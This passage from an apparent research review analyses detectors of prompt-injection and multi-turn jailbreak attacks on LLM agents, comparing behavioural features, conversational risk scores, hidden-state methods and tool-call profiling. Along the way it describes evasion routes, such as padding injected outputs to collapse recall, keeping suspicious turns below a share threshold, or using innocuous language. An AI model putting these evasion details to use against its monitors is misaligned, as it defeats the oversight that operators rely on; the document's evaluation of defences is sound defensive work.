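| High-risk calls in last three turns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Escalation | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Share of steps outside the request | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| New recipient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient copied from a fetched page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Velocity and escalation have the same values in all three sessions, so they cannot distinguish the attacks from the monthly routine. Only novelty distinguishes both attacks from the routine. But novelty depends on the account's previous sessions, which the prefix $S_{1:t}$ does not contain, so the host has to store and supply that history. Novelty will also flag the clerk's first message to a new accountant.

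Mismatch is hard to compute by counting, because a person or model has to decide what the request covers. Searching earlier text for the address takes little compute, but the search could miss an address that is spelled out in words on the page for the agent to assemble. Every feature is zero during the first two turns, so no detector that relies on these five could raise an alarm before the agent opens the payroll file.

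### The simulated test

Yu and Guo generated 12,000 sessions from templates that imitate file retrieval, email, web browsing and shell commands. The attacks belong to four families, including context laundering, which the payroll session resembles. They trained on 7,200 sessions, kept 2,400 for validation and tested on 2,400, half of them attacks. They scored each test session at several points as it unfolded, which gave about 6,000 cases.

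They compared the detector with four baselines:

- The rule filter counts words about overriding instructions, secrets and actions, and fires at three matches.
- The prompt-only classifier uses Qwen3-4B, a language model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, to turn the current prompt and any outside content into a vector, which a logistic regression then scores.
- The single-step classifier is, by Yu and Guo's own account, equivalent to the prompt-only one, so there are really three baselines.
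- The three-turn window uses the same language model to encode the last three turns together.

Precision is the share of alarms triggered by real attacks. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, the F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high.

| Detector | AUROC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule filter | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
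| Prompt-only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Single-step | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 15% | 42.9 ms |
| Three-turn window | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Behavioural detector | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

The behavioural detector missed about 96 of the 1,200 attack sessions, compared with 276 for the three-turn window, 384 for the rule filter and 1,020 for the prompt-only classifier. Yu and Guo conclude that a classifier that reads one turn at a time cannot detect a signal spread over several turns, however good its language model is.

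The detector's ninefold speed advantage over the text-based baselines matters less than it sounds. Yu and Guo report that the detector's 4.6 milliseconds is 0.6 per cent of the time allowed for the agent's model to plan a step, which implies about 770 milliseconds per step. Few users would notice an extra 43 milliseconds on top of that. The saving in hardware is probably worth more, because the detector ran on a single processor thread while the baselines needed a graphics card. The baselines only encode text, and a language model that writes out a verdict, like the judge in Yang's test, is far slower.

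### What the comparison measures

The language model's prompt-only classifier separated attacks from benign sessions far better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.85, but stopped only 15 per cent of attack sessions. Its precision of 1.00 suggests that its threshold was very high, and a lower one would have caught more attacks. The ablation also suggests this, since the 11 prompt features alone had a slightly lower AUROC of 0.81 but stopped 62 per cent of attack sessions.

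Thresholds also affect the comparison with the three-turn window. For every 100 attack cases, the window raised 55 correct alarms and about 0.6 false ones, while the behavioural detector raised 66 correct alarms and about seven false ones. Even allowing for rounding in the published figures, the behavioural detector raised at least eight times as many false alarms. A detector that fires more readily will stop more attacks, so some of the gap between 77 and 92 per cent may come from the choice of threshold. Setting both detectors to the same false-alarm rate would have shown how much. The behavioural detector also leads in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but only by 0.97 to 0.94. Half the test sessions were attacks, so its precision of 0.90 would be lower where attacks are rarer.

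A bigger difficulty is how Yu and Guo defined an attack. They labelled a session adversarial if it ended in an unsafe event, meaning either a sensitive file read together with data leaving the company, or unauthorised privileged execution. Their features count high-risk tool calls, so the classifier's inputs describe much the same events that determine the label. A host could also apply the first half of the definition directly, by recording whether the agent has read a sensitive file and blocking any later transfer out of the company.

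By construction, that rule would stop nearly every data leak in the corpus. Its false alarms would be the harmless sessions in which the agent reads a sensitive file and then sends something outside, as in the monthly email to the accountant. Yu and Guo don't report how many such sessions the corpus contains. If there are few, a rule with one bit of memory would do about as well as the detector's 180 trees. If there are many, Yu and Guo should have reported separately how well the detector tells them from attacks, because that would be its most valuable result. None of the four baselines resembles this rule.

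The opening turns of attack sessions, which also count as attack cases, raise another doubt. Suppose that attacks and harmless sessions open in the same way, as in the payroll example, and that every opening is among the 6,000 cases. Then 1,200 attack openings and 1,200 harmless openings are indistinguishable, and a detector can do no better than chance on pairs of them. With $P$ attack cases and $N$ harmless cases, even a detector that ranked every other pair correctly could reach at most

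$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1200}{P}\cdot\frac{1200}{N} \le 1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1200^2}{3000^2} = 0.92.$$

The limit is highest when $P$ and $N$ are equal, so an uneven split would lower it. The reported AUROC is 0.97, so unless Yu and Guo left out many of the opening turns, attack sessions in the corpus must differ from harmless ones at the start. The difference could be legitimate evidence, such as a fetched page that already looks suspicious, or a by-product of the templates, which a real attacker would not reproduce. Yu and Guo say that simulated data cannot reflect the variety of real attacks, but their figures do not show whether the detector learned features of attacks, of the generator, or of both.

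### Which features did the work

In the ablation, Yu and Guo trained the detector on one group of features at a time, and then on all groups except one.

| Feature group | F1, group alone | Stopped, group alone | F1 without the group | Stopped without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (11) | 0.57 | 62% | 0.75 | 87% |
| Session (8) | 0.74 | 86% | 0.65 | 86% |
| Tool (6) | 0.00 | 0% | 0.77 | 95% |
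| Context (6) | 0.27 | 33% | 0.82 | 97% |
| Fraud-inspired (11) | 0.76 | 87% | 0.68 | 76% |
| All 42 features | 0.81 | 94% | – | – |

The fraud-inspired features alone perform nearly as well as the full detector, which stops 94 per cent of attack sessions with them and 76 per cent without them. Yu and Guo's figures contradict their claim that removing this group does the most damage and that removing any other has a neutral or marginal effect. Removing the session features lowers F1 to 0.65, further than removing the fraud-inspired ones. Removing the prompt features lowers the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.92, as much as removing the fraud-inspired group.

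Dropping the context group makes the detector slightly better, perhaps because the templates filled these fields with values that had little to do with the attacks. Information about who is logged in, and from where, might be much more useful in a real company. Yu and Guo mention that fraud systems rely on internet addresses, device fingerprints and login times. The ablation is therefore weak evidence for leaving context out of a working system.

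The full detector also scores differently in the two tables. Its F1 is 0.76 in the main comparison and 0.81 in the ablation, and it stops 92 per cent of attack sessions in the first and 94 per cent in the second. Yu and Guo mention a larger validation run, so the tables may come from different data, but they don't explain the difference. The 0.05 gap in F1 matters because it is as large as the detector's lead over the three-turn window.

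Yu and Guo call the detector compatible with existing guardrails, and nothing in its design conflicts with that, but they did not run it together with any of the baselines. The rule filter missed 384 attack sessions and the detector missed about 96, so the pair would miss between none and about 96, depending on how many sessions both missed. The closest they came to testing a combination was removing the prompt features from the detector, which cut the share of attacks stopped from 94 to 87 per cent. The text evidently provided useful information beyond what behaviour provided, at least within one model.

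### Behavioural features on other data

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment or run the detector on a working agent's logs, and there seems to be no public code that would make this easy. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of comparable detectors, but not Yu and Guo's. Several later experiments test similar features on other sessions, with much weaker results.

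*AgentDrift* (2026) is a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions that includes a deliberately crude detector. The detector reduces each session to six numbers, including the counts of steps and outside recipients, and reaches an AUROC of 0.734. It flagged 88.0 per cent of the sessions in which an injection had fully taken over the agent, but 8.2 per cent of those in which the agent only partly followed the attacker, which is below its false-positive rate of 10.5 per cent on harmless sessions. Counting outside recipients helps detect attacks that send data to strangers in bulk, but does almost nothing to detect those that slightly change a legitimate task.

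Abbasi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on ten behavioural features from the same benchmark, such as the length of the session, the variety of tools, the share of calls that change something and the length of the tools' outputs. The model had an AUROC of 0.830. At a threshold that caught 79.5 per cent of attacks, it also flagged 28.4 per cent of harmless sessions. They then tested the model on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real language models carry out office, travel and banking tasks while exposed to injections. Its AUROC there was 0.482, no better than chance. A model trained on AgentDojo with the same ten features reached 0.741, so the features carry some information, but the original model did not transfer to AgentDojo.

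Much of what the model had learned was the length of tool outputs. In the *AgentDrift* sessions, even the harmless steps of attacked sessions had short outputs, which suggests that the difference came from the way the data were generated. An attacker can also change the length of outputs at will. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected output, the recall of a related model, which also counts the calls to each tool, fell from 77.1 to 3.3 per cent. They did not check whether the longer injections would still fool an agent. A similar artefact of data generation would explain how Yu and Guo's detector could score above 0.92, but nobody has looked for one in their corpus.

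The way researchers split their data can also inflate a detector's score. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on recorded sessions from eight language models, using only each tool's name, a numerical code for its parameters and the length of its response. The AUROC was 0.898 with a random split, but fell to 0.640 when no task appeared in both the training and the test data. The classifier had largely learned which tools go with which task. Yu and Guo split their sessions at random, so the same templates probably produced both their training and their test data. However, Abbasi and colleagues found that holding out tasks made no clear difference on *AgentDrift*.

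Adding the text of the parameters and responses raised Zavrak's result on unseen tasks from 0.640 to 0.891, which suggests that detectors that mostly count events may perform poorly. However, the attacks in that data falsify a tool's inputs or outputs and leave the sequence of calls mostly unchanged. Behavioural features should do better on attacks that need an unusual sequence, which are the ones Yu and Guo had in mind.

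King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on a real agent in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Haiku 4.5 running in Anthropic's coding tool, many with staged attacks. Like Yu and Guo, they used XGBoost on structured features, including 29 about the prompt, the tool descriptions, the calls and how new each result was. On kinds of attack absent from training, these 29 features gave an AUROC of at most 0.75. Adding a record of what the tools' processes did in the operating system raised it to 0.85.

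The reason is clearest when a tampered tool reads a password and hides it in a log file. Neither event appears in the agent's transcript, and no choice of $f$ can make up for an event that is missing from $S_{1:t}$. Ten detectors that used only the transcript and the tool descriptions averaged 0.586 on these attacks, even though the training data included examples of them. The same detectors averaged 0.976 with the operating system's record. If the payroll tool itself had been tampered with and had copied the file elsewhere, every feature of the payroll session would have stayed at an ordinary value.

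Session length is a further obstacle for features that depend on what is normal for a user. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) calls AgentDojo's runs of three to five tool calls too short for behavioural modelling, and joins 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls. Its detector starts scoring only at the twentieth event, so in a trial with sessions of about 20 calls it was active for a tenth of the events. Yu and Guo's sessions are far shorter, at about 2.5 scored points each. Their detector can still work because it learned from labelled attacks and does not have to establish a user's habits within the session. But the windows and rates it borrows from fraud detection have little to summarise after two or three turns, and the test does not show how they perform over sessions with hundreds of calls.

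## Scoring risk as a conversation develops

Behavioural features provide little information while a user and an agent are only talking. An attacker can use those turns to collect a forbidden procedure in harmless-looking pieces, or to wear down the model's refusals one request at a time. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). They define it by three conditions: the session as a whole breaks a policy, no single turn reaches a turn-level filter's threshold, and a score that uses the history would cross its own threshold.

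### Three signals and their weighted sum

The framework updates three signals after every turn. The first is semantic drift. A small sentence encoder turns the user's opening intent into a vector $e_0$ and a summary of the conversation at turn $t$ into a vector $e_t$. Drift is

$$S_1(t) = 1 - \frac{e_0 \cdot e_t}{\lVert e_0\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert},$$

which is 0 if the two point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

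The second signal tracks what the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Every attribute has a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For entity $k$, let $w_k$ be the total weight disclosed so far, $w_k^{\max}$ the most that could be disclosed and $a_k$ the share of its attributes already out. Then

$$S_2(t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, a_k^2}{\sum_k w_k^{\max}}.$$

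Suppose an employee has four attributes, one at each level: name, job title, salary and bank account. Once the agent has revealed the name and title, $S_2$ is 0.05. Revealing the salary raises it to 0.28, and revealing the bank account raises it to 1.00. Because of the square, the last attributes revealed add much more to $S_2$ than the first.

The formula has a weakness, at least if the sums run over all the entities mentioned so far, because mentioning new entities can lower the score. If the agent then names nine coworkers and discloses nothing else about them, $S_2$ falls from 1.00 to 0.10, although the first employee's data remains disclosed. Mishra and colleagues state that the index cannot fall while each turn discloses something new, but that is true only if the set of entities is fixed.

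The third signal measures whether refusals are becoming less frequent. The software marks each response 1 if it contains refusing or hedging words and 0 if it doesn't, fits a straight line through the marks in a recent window, and reverses the sign of the slope to get $S_3$. Three refusals followed by three compliant answers give an $S_3$ of 0.26.

The weighted sum, with the default weights, is

$$\mathrm{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,\frac{S_1(t)}{2} + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa S_3(t)}},$$

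where $\kappa$ controls how sharply the last term responds. The default warning threshold is 0.45. In the payroll session, every step is about payroll, so drift stays low, and the agent never refuses, so the third term stays flat. Only $S_2$ moves, when the salaries appear, and it moves just as much when the clerk sends the monthly file to the accountant.

CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small recurrent network. At each turn it takes eight numbers, including the three signals, the length of the response and the score from any existing turn-level filter. It combines them with its memory of earlier turns and returns a probability that the session is unsafe. During training, a second output predicts the session's length from the network's memory, and the network is penalised when that prediction is accurate. A variant called CRA-Net DA applies the same penalty to predictions of the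 type of attack in the session.

### The length confound

The penalty on length responds to a flaw in CoSafe, an earlier collection of 750 gradual attacks and 1,050 other conversations. The gradual attacks all have three user turns and the others all have one, so counting turns separates the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. The weighted sum scored 0.9999, which is no better than counting turns. Also, many of the one-turn conversations are direct attacks, so the test didn't compare attacks with harmless use.

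The weighted sum performed much worse on other data. With a threshold set on CoSafe, it flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. When Mishra and colleagues compared the CoSafe attacks with ShareGPT chats of the same length, the AUROC was 0.083, so the harmless chat had the higher score in about 92 per cent of pairs. Drift measures changes of topic, and ordinary users change topic more often than attackers, who tend to stay on one.

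### Equal-length sessions and harmless twins

CRA-Bench, their own benchmark, removes the length cue. Its first version has 600 attack sessions and 600 harmless counterparts on matching topics, all with eight user turns. The attacks split a forbidden request into fragments, condition the model to comply, or collect facts about a person. Because templates generated the text, a detector could memorise phrases, so the second version adds eight paraphrases of each template, written by GPT-4o-mini. A larger paraphrased set adds attacks that draw the model into an unrestricted persona and attacks that hide a harmful request among long harmless turns.

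The last column of the table comes from a separate test on attacks that the paper describes as human-written. All values are AUROC.

| Detector | First version | Paraphrased | Paraphrased, five kinds | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.523 | 0.063 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | – | 0.919 |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.919 | 0.919 | – | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | – |
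| Llama Guard 3, full transcript | – | – | 0.996 | 0.695 |
| Qwen3Guard, full transcript | – | – | 0.992 | 0.997 |

The weighted sum is close to chance on average on CRA-Bench, but its scores vary widely between kinds of attack. On the paraphrased version it reached 0.97 for fragmented requests and 0.98 for conditioning, but 0.34 for collecting facts. The harmless twins in that last group discuss people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and contain more recognisable names and places than the attacks, which have fictional targets. Other weights help somewhat, and a search over the five-kind set reached 0.784 with 95 per cent of the weight on fading refusals and none on drift.

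CRA-Net's score fell from 0.993 to 0.829 after the paraphrasing, which suggests that it had memorised part of the templates. CRA-Net DA lost no accuracy, but neither version performs well on unfamiliar attacks. When trained on four kinds of attack and tested on the fifth, CRA-Net scored 0.34 on fragmented requests and 0.42 on collected facts, both worse than chance.

This makes its 0.919 on human-written attacks surprising. That test pairs the 750 CoSafe attacks with 222 ShareGPT chats, all with three user turns. The weighted sum gets an AUROC of 0.063, so flagging the conversations with the safest scores would give 0.937, higher than either version of CRA-Net. The two collections evidently differ in some simple way, and CRA-Net may have learned to detect that difference instead of the attacks. The difference may have helped Qwen3Guard too.

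A fairer test would take attacks and harmless conversations from the same kind of source. For the attacks, it could use the 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks described in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026).

### False alarms and turns to detection

CRA-Net's ranking did not carry over into a usable threshold. With the threshold chosen on CRA-Bench, it caught only 20.7 per cent of the human-written attacks, with 1.8 per cent false alarms. On about 1,000 harmless ShareGPT conversations, thresholds meant to catch 90 per cent of attacks gave very different results depending on the training set:

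| Detector | False alarms after three kinds of attack | False alarms after five kinds |
|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net | 20% | 80% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0% | 100% |

Mishra and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on harmless traffic instead. For CRA-Net DA, this raises it from 0.476 to 0.492, and they report that false alarms fall from 100 per cent to zero while the share of attacks caught rises from 90 to 100 per cent. But a higher threshold cannot catch more attacks from the same sessions, so the 90 per cent may be the target they calibrated to and not a measurement. If raising the threshold by 0.016 is enough to go from flagging every harmless chat to flagging none, a small change in how people talk to the system could bring all the false alarms back. They also measured the zero false-alarm rate on the same conversations they used to set the threshold.

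On the first version of CRA-Bench, CRA-Net raised its alarm an average of 1.83 turns before the end of the eight-turn session, and CRA-Net DA raised its alarm 3.65 turns before the end. CRA-Net DA's earlier warning is less impressive because it also flagged 29.2 per cent of the harmless twins, compared with 0.8 per cent for CRA-Net.

### Guard models given the full transcript

Part of the apparent benefit of specialised detectors that model a trajectory may come from seeing more than one turn. In the table, the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, a general content classifier not trained on CRA-Bench, scored at least 0.99 in both of its tests when given the whole transcript.

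*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) isolates that effect by giving the same detector either the current user turn or all the user turns so far. Adding the history raised accuracy from 77.2 to 89.3 per cent and cut false alarms from 51.2 to 22.0 per cent and misses from 6.3 to 4.2 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations, which would mean 24 fewer false alarms and three fewer misses. A second classifier in the same experiment flagged every conversation with or without the history, so the added context did not correct its badly placed threshold.

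Giving a guard model the full transcript isn't always enough, either. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.996 on CRA-Bench but only 0.695 on the human-written attacks. In tests by Wang, Ji and colleagues, guard models that received the dialogue showed no sign of protecting against conversations that adapted to the model's replies. A full-transcript guard is therefore a baseline that a specialised detector should beat, and so far CRA-Net has not beaten the better of the two guards.

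Mishra and colleagues defend CRA-Net on compute, privacy and timing. The network itself takes 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn session, but computing its three signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 takes 84 milliseconds for the whole transcript, so running it after every turn would take about as long. Computing the signals also takes longer as the session grows, reaching 1,743 milliseconds per turn at 128 turns, because the software recomputes them over everything said so far. The paper gives a figure of about 1.2 seconds per session for Qwen3Guard, but its table of timings has no measurement for that model.

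Long sessions are also a problem for guard models, because a guard that rereads the conversation after every turn processes 36 turns' worth of text in an eight-turn session and 5,050 in a 100-turn session. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) reduces this processing by training guard models on conversations compressed into a single message. With Qwen3Guard and a hyphenated format, the average input fell from 3,231 to 173 tokens, and the model still caught 93.8 per cent of attacks. This weakens the objection that guard models need too much computation, though compression could remove details of tool results that an agent's guardrail needs.

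The privacy argument applies to GPT-4o-mini, which requires sending transcripts to another company, but not to a small open model that runs on the operator's own machines. CRA-Net scores every turn, whereas the experiment gave the guards only finished transcripts. But a host can also run a guard on each prefix of a conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes early detection this way, with an alarm at the first prefix whose score exceeds the threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that scores each token of a response as the model produces it. How early the guards would have caught the CRA-Bench attacks is unknown, but it would be easy to test.

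### Why averaging turn scores hides an attack

A guardrail that runs as a proxy between an application and its model may have to decide within microseconds, so it can use only pattern matching and arithmetic, not a language model. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) gives a formula for such a proxy. Hand-written patterns give each user message or tool result a score, for example 0.5 for an attempt to change the model's role and 0.3 for a claim that an administrator has given permission. The proxy then has to combine the scores from different turns.

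An average is the obvious choice, but it cannot register persistence. If every turn scores $s$, then for any weights $w_i$

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s}{\sum_i w_i} = s,$$

so twenty suspicious turns score the same as one. With a threshold of 0.7, an attacker can send messages that score 0.5 for as long as they like. An average also dilutes a single glaring message, since one turn at 0.9 among nine clean ones averages 0.09.

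Corll starts from the highest turn score instead and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\bigl(1,\; p + 0.45\,m + 0.15\max(0, C-1) + \beta_e + \beta_r\bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the highest turn score, $m$ is the share of turns that match any pattern, and $C$ is the number of pattern categories matched. The bonus $\beta_e$ is 0.2 if the scores keep rising over the last three or more turns, and $\beta_r$ is 0.7 if the user keeps resubmitting nearly the same message. Each bonus is otherwise zero. The first three rows below are Corll's examples, and the fourth adds six harmless turns to the third.

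| Turn scores | Plain average | Peak + Accumulation | Verdict at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.41 | Allow |
| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 (two categories) | 0.20 | 0.88 | Block |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Block |
| The same four turns and six harmless ones | 0.20 | 0.68 | Allow |

The last row shows that the formula still relies partly on averaging, because $m$ is an average. An attacker who keeps to one category at 0.5 can stay below the threshold by keeping the share of matching turns under 44 per cent. Counting the matching turns instead of taking their share would close this gap but would probably flag more harmless long conversations.

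In the evaluation, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8 per cent) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2 per cent). The false-alarm rate is the more convincing figure because nearly all the harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. Corll assembled almost all the attacks from sentences sorted into the formula's own pattern categories, so the test is much better evidence of how well the formula adds up matches than of whether its patterns would match a new attack. Corll reports tuning all the settings on separate data, but the tuning chart gives the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations as the final test.

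The formula caught nothing on two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language throughout. Corll leaves these out of the main results as a different problem. That is fair for a paper about aggregation, but an operator has to deal with both kinds of attack. The payroll session also uses innocuous language. None of its text would match a pattern, so every turn would score zero, and so would the whole session.

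### Summing changes inside the model

A detector can also avoid scoring text altogether and measure how the agent's own model responds to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, do this with a system called DART. As a language model processes its context, each layer represents the text so far as a vector, the hidden state. DART records the state $h_i$ before each new user message or tool result and $h_{i+1}$ after it. It then measures how far the change points in a direction $u$ associated with harmful sessions:

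$$r_i = (h_{i+1} - h_i)\cdot u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i\le t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0)\cdot u.$$

DART raises an alarm when $A_t$ exceeds a threshold. The intermediate states cancel when the $r_i$ are summed, so $A_t$ depends only on the current state and the starting one. The largest $r_i$ still indicates which message or tool result moved the model most.

To find $u$, the researchers subtract the average change in harmless sessions from the average change in harmful ones. This direction scores single steps fairly well, but the scores work badly when added up over a session. In one analysis of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary harmless step scored about −6. After six such steps the total is −36, and an injection that adds 20 raises it only to −16, which is still lower than the total after the first step. In all 40 attacked runs, the total peaked at the first step. DART therefore removes from $u$ the average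 harmless change and the main directions in which harmless changes vary. Those directions mostly encoded how far the session had progressed and whether the new text came from a user or a tool.

The correction matters most when an attack takes up only a few steps. On ASEval, a benchmark that plants injections in otherwise ordinary tool sessions, it raised the AUROC from 0.57–0.71 to 0.94–0.98 on five of six models, and to 0.90 on the sixth. DART caught 60 to 85 per cent of the attacks without a false alarm, but each model was tested on only 40 harmless sessions, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. On MT-AgentRisk, which splits a harmful task into user requests that look acceptable, DART caught every attack and flagged 12 per cent of harmless sessions.

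Detecting an attack did not always stop it. After an alarm, DART sends the agent a reminder that quotes the suspicious text and instructs it not to comply. With this reminder, the share of attacks that the agent did not refuse fell from 84 to 25 per cent on MT-AgentRisk and from 97 to 52 per cent on ASEval. But in one test of injections designed to steal data, the reminder raised attack success on Qwen3-8B from 33 to 87 per cent, apparently because the small model treated the quoted instruction as a new one. Replacing the suspicious tool result with a placeholder reduced attack success to zero.

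DART adds 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step, and building it into the agent's own processing would add almost no delay. But it needs the model's hidden states, so operators who rent a model through a commercial API cannot use it. It also responds mainly to the presence of an injected instruction, whether or not the instruction is harmful. When the researchers put a harmless request in the same wrapper as an attack, DART flagged it 98 per cent of the time. An agent that has to follow the steps in a configuration file would therefore probably trigger it during normal work. For misuse with no injected text, where the agent itself chooses an unsafe action, DART's AUROC was at most 0.71.

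## Detecting anomalies in the record of tool calls

An operator without access to a model's hidden states can still log its tool calls. Some detectors reduce that log to hand-chosen counts and flags, while others learn from the sequence of calls itself. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of one agent's normal sessions and flags departures from it. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small neural network to score how well a list of steps fits its task. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to identify the first faulty step.

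| | TraceAegis | Trajectory Guard | TrajAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Order, inputs and outputs of the tool calls | The task and the list of steps | The task, plus the agent's reasoning, action and result at each step |
| Training data | Normal sessions of the agent it will watch | 5,752 normal sequences from two public collections | About 57,000 sessions, half with a planted fault |
| Output | Normal or abnormal, and which check failed | Normal or abnormal | Normal or abnormal, and the first faulty step |
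| After an alarm | Somebody investigates | The host decides | The agent goes back to the state before the fault and tries again |

### A profile of normal sessions

TraceAegis works from the log of a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning. It builds the profile in three steps:

1. It sorts the tools into levels by the order in which normal sessions call them. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, the tool that looks up symptoms is on level 1, the tool that analyses them is on level 2, and the departments' tools share level 3 because their order can vary.
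2. It cuts each session into units that follow the levels. A session that calls orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department.
3. A language model summarises units with the same sequence of tools into a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

A new session first goes through a structural check, which it fails if any of its units has never occurred before. If it passes, a language model does a semantic check of whether the conditions in the rules hold. A session in which a patient with foot pain ends up in the ear, nose and throat department passes the structural check but fails the semantic one.

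The payroll attack would pass the structural check if the clerk's monthly routine uses the same four tools in the same order. The semantic check would catch it only if the rule specifies the accountant's address, rather than just requiring an email comparing deductions.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on simulated agents for a clinic and for a car manufacturer's purchasing department. Each agent had 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions had a new sequence of calls, and half had a familiar sequence with altered content. Five language models judged the sessions directly and then as part of TraceAegis. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy, which fit a test with 300 normal sessions per agent.

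| Language model | Clinic: F1 alone | Clinic: F1 with TraceAegis | Clinic: false alarms with TraceAegis | Purchasing: F1 alone | Purchasing: F1 with TraceAegis | Purchasing: false alarms with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 3% | 0.842 | 0.932 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 8% | 0.648 | 0.936 | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 9% | 0.846 | 0.906 | 12% |
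| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 16% | 0.543 | 0.922 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 36% | 0.512 | 0.739 | 22% |

The profile helped every model, but the false-alarm rate still depends heavily on which model writes and applies the rules. A poor profile can be worse than none. Without the levels, GPT-OSS-120B mixed several kinds of hospital visit into one rule, and its F1 on the clinic fell to 0.499, below the 0.865 it reached with no profile.

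In a separate exercise at a technology company, testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. They hid instructions in a configuration file that made the agent either write its report before verifying its findings or run a script that connected to an outside machine. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such sessions. Liu, Ruan and colleagues call this an accuracy of 94.3 per cent, but it is recall, which does not measure how many alarms the company's ordinary sessions would raise. The agent's five fixed stages also make it about the easiest kind to profile.

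### A compact sequence model

Trajectory Guard has no profile of a particular agent. A sentence encoder turns the task and each step into vectors. One branch of the network compresses the task into a vector $v_T$ of 128 numbers. The other is a recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and compresses them into a second vector $v_S$ of the same size. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original steps $s$ from $v_S$, with the result $\hat{s}$. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors, training reduces

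$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; d(v_T, v_S) - d(v_T, v_S') + 1\bigr) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MSE}(s, \hat{s}),$$

where $v_S'$ comes from a sequence that belongs to another task and MSE is the mean squared error. The first term teaches the network which plans suit which tasks. The second teaches it which steps normally occur together and in what order. Because all the training sequences are normal, an abnormal one should lie far from its task or rebuild badly.

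For the test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into normal sequences that the network had not seen. In one example, it added a search for new apps to the steps for handling a customer's request about roaming charges. Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.88 on Galileo, a collection of business tasks in plain language, and 0.94 on AgentAlign, which contains structured tool calls. Its combined score of 0.92 equalled GPT-4o mini's and was slightly below Gemini Flash 1.5's 0.95. Detectors that average the step vectors and ignore their order scored at most 0.69. Judging by its precision and recall, Trajectory Guard flagged about 5 per cent of normal sequences.

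The detector took 32 milliseconds per sequence on a graphics card and 161 on an ordinary processor, compared with 556 to 734 for three LLM judges. The judges' times include network delay because they ran behind commercial APIs. Jiao and Anderson later timed a guard model with four billion parameters at 53 milliseconds, because its verdict is only two tokens long. The two tests are not directly comparable, but a language model evidently doesn't have to be ten times slower than the detector.

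GPT-5 made every abnormal sequence longer than the normal one it came from, which may have inflated the F1. Advani found that the network rebuilds long sequences less accurately even when they are valid, so some of the score may reflect length. Replacing steps instead of adding them would have removed this doubt. In any case, the network does worse on long sessions, with F1 falling from 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

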